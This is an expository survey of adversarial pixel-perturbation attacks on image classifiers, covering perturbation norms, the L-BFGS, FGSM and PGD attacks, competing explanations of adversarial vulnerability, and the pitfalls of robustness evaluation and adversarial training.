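# Adversarial pixel perturbations: L-BFGS, FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, and sparse and black-box attacks

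## What is being attacked and how the change is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an image's pixels that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and to a person it usually looks the same as the original. In a typical case from *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), the image-recognition network VGG-19 identified a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence, but misidentified it after they shifted each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range.

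Researchers compute such changes largely to find out how robust a model is. They call any method for doing so an attack, though Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, find the word misleading, since the adversary never touches the network itself, only its input. Much of the work uses three public image collections:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits as grey images of 28×28 pixels.
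- CIFAR-10 holds colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes.
- ImageNet holds larger photographs, and the usual task sorts them into 1,000 classes.

### The classifier and its input gradient

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. A colour image of h × w pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so it enters the model as a list x of d = 3hw numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model passes this list through a series of layers and ends with one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

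pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the problem this way, as does most later work. The margin is a useful summary of a prediction. It equals the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so it is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong.

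Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. The loss is about 0.1 when p_y is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p_y is 0.01.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Both rely on backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, starting from the loss and working backwards. Carried all the way back to the image, the calculation yields the input gradient: the derivative ∂L/∂xᵢ for every pixel value. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass give all of these derivatives together. For a small perturbation δ,

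L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) δᵢ

so the sign of each derivative tells the attacker which way to move that value, and its size tells how much the move is worth.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, worked the gradient out by hand for a small network with a single hidden layer and one output g between 0 and 1. Write aₖ for the activation of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ for the weight from input i to that unit, and wₖ for the weight from the unit to the output. Then

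∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ) vₖᵢ

The factor g(1 − g) can make a network seem more robust than it is. When the network classifies an input with high confidence, g is close to 0 or 1, so the factor is close to zero and the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Neural networks seemed much more robust to the attack by Biggio and colleagues than other classifiers did, because the search stalled after a few steps. When they added a second term that pulled the search towards typical examples of the other class, it no longer stalled and evasion became far more frequent.

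### Four measures of size

Researchers define a "small" perturbation in four ways. The table applies each definition to two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 color values.

| Measure | Definition | Every value changed by 8/255 | Ten pixels flipped fully in all three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 1,024 | 10 |
| ℓ1 | Σ\|δᵢ\| | 96.4 | 30 |
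| ℓ2 | √(Σδᵢ²) | 1.74 | 5.48 |
| ℓ∞ | largest \|δᵢ\| | 0.031 | 1 |

The ℓ2 figures come from √3,072 × 8/255 and from √30, since ten pixels hold thirty values. Which perturbation is the larger depends entirely on the measure: the ten-pixel change is smaller in ℓ0 and ℓ1 and larger in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A robustness figure therefore means little until its author states both the norm and the budget ε, the largest size the attacker may use. (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count unchanged, but everyone calls it one.)

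For a perturbation that changes k values, two inequalities link the measures:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √k · ‖δ‖∞  and  ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √k · ‖δ‖₂

These conversions are loose. Every perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 also lies within an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, so a model that withstands every perturbation within the ℓ2 budget also withstands every one within the ℓ∞ budget. The reverse does not hold, because an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 lets the attacker change a single value from 0 to 1. Robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to 0.031. The ℓ2 length of a fixed change to every value also grows with image size. On a 224×224 colour image, a common input size for ImageNet models, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12.2.

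Papers can be hard to compare because they differ in how they scale pixel values and what they count in ℓ0. Some use a scale of 0 to 255, where an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 becomes 8. ℓ0 can count either pixels or individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs, which gives 10 in the table; counting values would give 30.

Under any norm, x + δ must still be an image, so each of its entries must stay between 0 and 1. A value of 0.99, for example, can rise by only 0.01. The sizes in the table are therefore maximums for those two perturbations, and a full flip is possible only where a value starts at 0 or 1. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, point out that the same kind of constraint can protect part of an image, since an attack cannot alter a background pixel whose lower and upper limits both equal its original value.

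None of the four measures closely matches human vision. Carlini and Wagner write that no distance metric perfectly measures perceived similarity, and they decline to say which is best. Researchers still use the norms because they are exact, easy to compute, and reproducible.

### Two questions and one kind of answer

An attack can look for the highest loss within a given budget:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

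Or it can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

In *AttackBench*, a comparison of 102 attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) sort gradient-based attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks seek the most confident mistake within a set distance from the original image, and minimum-distance attacks seek the smallest change that causes a mistake. They note that these goals conflict, because making the model more confident in its mistake requires a larger change.

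Biggio and Roli think the fixed-budget question is the right one for security. A real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, and in their view minimal perturbations support claims only about an average level of change. That objection is fair against papers that report only a mean or median distance, but it is weaker when the evaluator keeps the distance for each image. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, count how many distances fall below each ε, which gives the accuracy at every budget from a single run.

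Neither problem can usually be solved exactly, as Dong and colleagues note. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that the model classifies correctly under *all* allowed perturbations. Computing it for a norm budget is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according to *RobustBlack* (2024), which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful perturbation proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, because a better search might have succeeded. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Stronger attacks bring it closer to the true value but usually take more computation, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient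 Descent* (2025) explains.

Certified methods prove that no allowed perturbation can change the prediction for some images, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. This bound is often far below the true value, especially when the model was trained without certification.

Attack success rate, the other common figure, has more than one definition. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 500 of those. Robust accuracy is 40%. Dong and colleagues divide by the number of images the model originally classified correctly, so their success rate is 500/900, or about 56%. Cinà and colleagues also count the 100 images the model originally misclassified, as successes at distance zero, so their rate is 600/1,000, or 60%. The two definitions agree if the model makes no mistakes on clean images.

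### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class t, so the condition C(x + δ) ≠ y becomes C(x + δ) = t, and the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. The targeted goal is harder, and how hard depends on t, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest target, the hardest target and one picked at random. On ImageNet they sample 100 of the 1,000 classes to reduce computation. Accuracy under an attack on a single random target will generally be higher than under an equally good untargeted attack, so the two should not share a column in a results table. "Targeted" also has another sense in the security literature, where Biggio and Roli use it for attacks on particular samples or users and call an attack that aims for a particular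 wrong class "error-specific".

An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture, weights and gradients. Dong and colleagues also include knowledge of any built-in defence in their definition, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the training data. Few real attackers know this much, but according to NIST, the main reason to study this case is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

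Black-box access means that the attacker has neither weights nor gradients. It covers three quite different situations:

- With no queries at all, the attacker builds or downloads a surrogate model, attacks that, and relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to work on another.
- With scores, the attacker submits images and reads back probabilities or logits. Small differences between the answers can stand in for the missing gradient.
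- With labels only, the attacker learns the predicted class and nothing else. Most small changes to an image leave the label as it was, so most queries reveal very little.

The categories in the list are not sharply separated. NIST also classifies as transfer attacks some methods that train the surrogate on the target model's outputs, which requires querying the target. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training images showed animals.

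### Evasion before deep networks

These attacks predate the deep networks they now mostly target. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary in *Adversarial Classification*. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up evidence from each feature of a message and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. Each change to a feature has a cost to the spammer. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if the benefit of getting through exceeds their cost. This is the minimum-distance problem with words in place of pixels and costs in place of a norm. Dalvi and colleagues wrote it as an integer linear program and solved it approximately.

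Earlier work assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and asked what an adversary could do by submitting messages and seeing only how the filter labelled them. For linear classifiers with continuous features, they proved that a polynomial number of queries is enough to come as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the filter. For yes-or-no features where every change counts equally, they could guarantee at most twice the minimum number of changes. This label-only black-box attack came eight years before the date usually given for the start of the field.

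Many researchers still hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy had evaded one nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in only 0.025% of cases, and they attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli later pointed out that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. Šrndić and Laskov had taken the low success rate as evidence that the detector was robust, but it gave only an upper bound on the detector's robustness.

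Biggio and colleagues, now including Šrndić and Laskov, published a stronger attack the same year. It starts from a malicious sample and takes a small step along the gradient to make the sample look more harmless. If the step exceeds the maximum allowed distance, the algorithm projects the sample back to the edge of the allowed region. It repeats this process until progress stops. Against PDF detectors built on a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to evade detection. Attacks using a surrogate model trained on just 100 samples worked nearly as well as those with full knowledge of the detector.

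The same paper has an image example, in which the attack makes the classifier label an MNIST "3" as a "7". Biggio and Roli later described these digits as adversarial examples against nonlinear algorithms, but the classifier in that demonstration was linear. The attack was also allowed a large ℓ1 change of 5,000/255, about as much as turning twenty black pixels white.

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to find minimal perturbations for deep image networks, and they gave adversarial examples their name. Adversarial examples were "first discovered in 2013" only in this narrow sense. Guo and colleagues still credit the "pivotal discovery" to Szegedy's group alone, but NIST says that Szegedy's and Biggio's groups independently arrived at gradient-based attacks in 2013, and it traces evasion back as far as 1988. Szegedy's group set out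 to see what deep networks had learned, not to study security. They expected that changing a network's answer would take visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost impossible to see.

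## The first attacks: L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. For an image x they picked a wrong class l and looked for the smallest change that would make the network answer l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ over δ, subject to C(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

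This is the minimum-distance problem in its targeted form. They solved it approximately with L-BFGS, which gave the attack its name.

### How the L-BFGS attack works

A solver that follows gradients can't do anything with the condition C(x + δ) = l. The label stays the same until the perturbation crosses the decision boundary and then jumps, so almost everywhere it gives no hint of which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with the network's loss for class l, which falls smoothly as the network moves towards that answer:

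minimise c·‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, l) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The positive number c sets the price of size. If c is very large, the cheapest solution is to leave the image alone. If c is close to zero, size costs almost nothing and the solver makes the network as confident in l as it can. The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a target class l and a starting value of c.
2. Run L-BFGS to find the δ that minimises the sum.
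3. Check the label of x + δ. If it is l, raise c to press for a smaller change. If it is not, lower c.
4. Repeat until the successful and unsuccessful values of c are close together, and keep the smallest successful δ.

The paper describes a search for the *minimum* c that works, but in the printed formula c multiplies the size term. A larger c therefore gives a smaller perturbation, and the search has to find the largest c that still succeeds. Code that follows the paper's wording will produce needlessly large perturbations.

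Step 2 uses L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno). Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature and so makes better moves, but the table of second derivatives for a 224×224 colour image would have more than 22 billion entries. L-BFGS avoids building that table by estimating the curvature from the last few moves and how the gradient changed after each. It then uses the estimate to choose the next direction. The box-constrained version also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

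This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but the loss of a deep network isn't, so the attack returns a good perturbation with no guarantee that it is the smallest. It is also slow, because every solver step needs at least one forward and one backward pass, and the whole run starts again for each c. Using too few solver steps or too few values of c makes the network look more robust than it is. If an evaluator has used enough of both, repeating the attack with more should barely change the distances. Today the attack's main use is to reproduce old results, since later attacks kept the penalty and improved the objective.

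### What the first attack found

Szegedy and colleagues tried the attack on small MNIST networks, the 2012 ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per value, √(Σδᵢ²/n), which is the ℓ2 length divided by √n. On 64 images given to AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065, or about 1.7 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

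The MNIST experiments compared computed changes to the images with random noise. Computed changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, both for a linear classifier and for a network with two hidden layers. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for a person to read, but 51% were still classified correctly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, also larger than the computed changes, caused no errors on the two-layer networks' training images. Many of the computed examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for.

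So the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, spread through the space of images like the rational numbers among the real numbers. A test set would almost never contain an adversarial example, even though there would be one close to every test image.

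They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could amplify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. They pointed out that a large limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would have ruled them out.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a much simpler explanation for adversarial examples and an attack that needs much less computation. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If that is right, an attacker can treat the loss as linear around the image and find a perturbation with a one-line formula.

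Write g for the input gradient at x. In the linear approximation, a perturbation δ raises the loss by Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ. The attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible while keeping every |δᵢ| at or below ε. Each term contains only one pixel value, so the attacker can deal with each value separately. If gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative the best choice is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The full perturbation is

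δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. After the step, the attacker clips x + δ back to the range from 0 to 1. For a targeted attack on class t, the attacker takes the gradient of the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Under an ℓ2 budget the best direction is the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

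with a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂. The two versions spread the change very differently. The sign step moves a pixel value with a derivative of 0.001 exactly as far as one with a derivative of 1, because an ℓ∞ budget charges nothing extra for moving both. The ℓ2 step moves the second value a thousand times further.

FGSM costs two passes, one forward and one backward, plus another forward pass to see whether it worked. The only real settings are ε and the norm. Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results for the ℓ∞ version:

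| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest value among several linear functions. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change of ε = 0.007.

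These values of ε are on different scales. The MNIST figure is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, where a change of 0.25 is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it can't be compared directly with a modern budget of 8/255. The 0.007 in the panda example is on GoogLeNet's own input scale, where it equals one level of an 8-bit image.

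### Why many tiny changes add up

The linear explanation is easiest to see in a classifier with a single score, w·x. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Suppose the image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, every weight has a size of 0.01, and ε is 8/255. If each value moves in the direction of its weight's sign, every one of the 3,072 small contributions pushes the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

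Now let each value move by +ε or −ε at random. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is only

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The computed change is about 55 times more effective than the random one, although it alters no pixel by more. In general, the effect of an aligned change grows with the number of inputs n, and the effect of a random change grows with √n.

This explains much of the noise comparison by Szegedy and colleagues. An MNIST image has 784 values, so for a linear score, random noise would need to be about 28 (√784) times larger than the best perturbation to have the same typical effect. They found that noise sixteen times larger than their computed changes fooled the classifier on about half the digits, which is the right order of magnitude.

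Goodfellow and colleagues had other evidence that adversarial examples don't lie in small pockets. When they moved an MNIST image along the FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples filled broad regions, and any direction close enough to the gradient's led into one. The researchers also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model that is confident only near examples it has stored. FGSM still raised the network's error to 55.4%, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%.

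"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether adversarial examples result from quirks of individual networks that would average out in an ensemble. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve together.

### Is linearity enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, thought the argument was flawed because adding pixels to an image increases both w·δ and w·x, the score that the attacker has to overturn. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, their ratio w·δ / w·x stays constant.

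They tested this on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, first with 28×28 images and then with the same digits enlarged to 200×200. The ℓ2 change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31. Per pixel, the change was about 0.16 at both sizes, so having fifty times as many inputs made the attack hardly any easier.

They also showed that linearity alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable, by building a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In every image the left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. Changing an image along the classifier's gradient turns a black right half grey and then white, at which point the image really belongs to the other class.

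Ten years later, the point about image size looks weaker for deep networks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to four sizes between 64×64 and 400×400 and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. Larger images were consistently easier to attack. One of the steeper cases was an adversarially trained EfficientNet that classified vegetable seeds. The root-mean-square change that was enough to fool it on 90% of images fell from about 6.6 levels out of 255 at the smallest size to 1.2 at the largest.

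The two results are compatible. Tanay and Griffin used a linear classifier and enlarged small digits by interpolation, which adds pixels but no detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used deep networks and started from detailed photographs. They leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the way the networks are built, but they cast doubt on a family of theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions. Those theorems assume that each class is spread fairly evenly through the space of images. Real classes take up so little volume that, for perturbations of realistic size, one well-known version gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, and so guarantees nothing.

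### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that natural images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A decision boundary has to cross the sheet in the right place, but the training images barely constrain the angle at which it crosses. A boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet classifies real images the same way as one that cuts straight through, but it leaves every image only a short distance from the boundary in a direction that leads off the sheet.

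They worked this out for linear classifiers. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 along the informative direction and one millionth along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but it reduces the distance from a typical image to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value.

In their experiments, linear classifiers tilted in this way when regularisation, the penalty on large weights, was too weak. Szegedy and colleagues' results fit this. As they raised the penalty on a linear MNIST classifier, the average change needed to fool it rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but its error on unaltered test images also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

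There is less evidence for deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions. This would explain why perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks look more like parts of real images.

### Fragile features that really do predict the label

Overfitting is one reason a boundary might tilt. Another is that the low-variance directions contain useful information, which is what Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show. They define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

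E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not discourage a network from using non-robust features.

To find out whether they exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10 training images, perturbed each one until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, because a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled images. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

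With random targets, a little ordinary information might still have leaked into the new labels. A harder version of the experiment made the new class depend on the old one, such as by relabeling all dogs as cats. The visible features of a dog then predicted "cat" throughout training, so a network that learned only those features would do worse than guessing on the real test set. The new network still got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that really do correlate with the target class.

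This is strong evidence, because it is hard to see how meaningless quirks of one network could train another network to recognise real cats. The relabelling experiment also changes how we might interpret boundary tilting. Tanay and Griffin distinguished tilt caused by overfitting from tilt that improves accuracy, and the experiment suggests that deep networks have a good deal of the second kind. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) has since reported the same sort of feature in medical data.

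The theory of non-robust features doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that other causes may exist, and cite adversarial examples built by Preetum Nakkiran from which a second network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate type that the theory leaves out.

### Crowded representations and oversized classes

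More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the cause is superposition inside the network, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't then all be at right angles, so activating one also activates others slightly. Normally few features are active at once, so the interference is small. But an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference with the same target adds up, much as small pixel changes do in the linear argument.

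Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they found only indirect signs of that reduction, because there is no direct way to measure superposition in real networks. They also had no way to adjust superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether more of it makes such a network easier to attack. They measured the toy networks' vulnerability with a weak attack, a single ℓ2 gradient step taken after adding a little noise.

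*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that attacks on synthetic data closely follow the directions the theory predicts, with a cosine similarity above 0.92. It concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this with Ilyas and colleagues' account. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak ones at every setting tested. But the design made that outcome likely, because no weak feature exceeded 0.2 and the attack's budget was roughly 1 by the paper's formula, enough to overwrite any of them.

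Another possible explanation for adversarial examples is that networks assign too much of the space of images to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence. The samples varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class vary along 10 to 20. If a class fills nearly the whole space, every image is close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller class regions, though even the best had around 250 dimensions.

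The correlation is clear, but the measurement makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Each sample starts as random noise and is changed only until the network is confident. In a fragile network a tiny change is enough, so the samples stay nearly as varied as the original noise. A high dimension may therefore partly reflect how close the class was to the starting points.

Gorton and Lewis write that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted, and that still seems right. The linear argument explains well why coordinated changes are more effective than random ones, but it doesn't predict which classifiers will be vulnerable. For networks trained on natural images, the best-supported explanation of vulnerability is reliance on useful but fragile features, though overfitting and interference probably contribute too.

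### What FGSM is still good for

FGSM remains a good first check on an evaluation, and it takes only three passes per image. An undefended network should lose most of its accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets. If it doesn't, the likely cause is a mistake in the code, such as a wrong pixel scale or the wrong labels.

FGSM also made adversarial training practical, since running L-BFGS on every training image had taken too much computation. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, its error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM.

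In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) propose to further reduce the computation needed for the single step. They skip the backward pass and use a linear formula to estimate the gradient from the network's internal state. They tested the method only on three language models, where it produced more successful attacks per second but often had a lower success rate. The formula has to be refitted for each model, and there is so far no evidence that the method helps with image models.

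### Why FGSM is too weak as the only test

FGSM computes the gradient at one point and takes a single step of full length. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so the step can pass over a region where the network is wrong and end where it is right again. FGSM doesn't check the points in between. Because it changes nearly every value by the full ε, it also gives little information about the smallest change that would have worked.

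A vanishing gradient causes a different failure. If the network is so confident that the computed gradient is exactly zero, then sign(g) is also zero and the attack returns the original image, which the evaluation counts as robust.

Training can also produce misleading gradients, and FGSM has done the most harm as a test in these cases. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, recount that researchers once believed early adversarial training protected networks even against white-box attacks. Others soon showed that the apparent protection relied on masked gradients, and got around it with different attacks. The 17.9% error of Goodfellow and colleagues' trained network is therefore only a lower limit on its error under the best attack at that budget. One warning sign is accuracy that rises with ε, since a larger budget includes every perturbation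 that a smaller one allows. Another is accuracy that stays high under FGSM but drops sharply when the attacker takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

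## Attacking within a fixed budget: projected gradient descent

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended FGSM to take several small steps and called the result the basic iterative method. They made adversarial images with both methods, printed them, photographed the prints with a phone and fed the photos to a classifier.

The method starts from the original image and repeats

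xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

Here gₖ is the input gradient at the current image xₖ, and α is the step size. The clip function keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. On the scale of 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which makes 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. With α = 1, a pixel value can move by ε in ε steps, so this schedule includes a few extra steps.

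They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget, ε = 2, but raising the budget to 32 made it hardly any more effective. The iterative method did better at every budget below 48. Beyond that FGSM overtook it, mainly because changes that large ruin the image for people too. A targeted version of the iterative method, which steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, made the network misclassify most images even at small budgets.

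### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the same loop, usually with a random starting point. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.) Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Draw each δᵢ at random between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the input gradient g at x + δ.
3. Replace δ with δ + α · sign(g).
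4. Project: cut every δᵢ back to the range from −ε to ε, then clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Stop if the model now gives a wrong class. Otherwise return to stage 2 until the steps run out.

With ε = 0.10, α = 0.04 and no random start, a pixel value that starts at 0.50 may move between 0.40 and 0.60. If the derivative of the loss with respect to that value stays positive, the first step takes it to 0.54 and the second to 0.58. The third would take it to 0.62, so the projection brings it back to 0.60. If the derivative then turns negative, the next step moves the value back to 0.56, a correction FGSM can't make because it takes only one step.

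Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so running 100 steps on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes two million passes if no image stops early.

Under an ℓ2 budget both the step and the projection change. The step is the ℓ2 version of FGSM's, with length α in place of ε:

δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

If the result is longer than ε, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation:

δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

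Suppose δ has two values, 0.3 and 0.4, so its length is 0.5. With ε = 0.25, the ℓ2 projection halves both, to 0.15 and 0.20. It shrinks small and large values by the same factor, whereas the ℓ∞ projection treats each value separately and changes only those over the limit. The attacker must then clip x + δ to the pixel range. Because x lies inside that range, clipping cannot lengthen δ, so the budget still holds.

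### Attack and training as one problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They wrote the attacker's problem and the defender's as a single formula, where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over images and their labels:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

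The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that attack. Min-max formulas like this go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. If the true maximum of the inner loss is small, no allowed perturbation can fool the network, whatever algorithm an attacker uses.

For each batch of training images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network, then takes an ordinary training step to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The new weights also change which perturbation is worst, but by Danskin's theorem the step still lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

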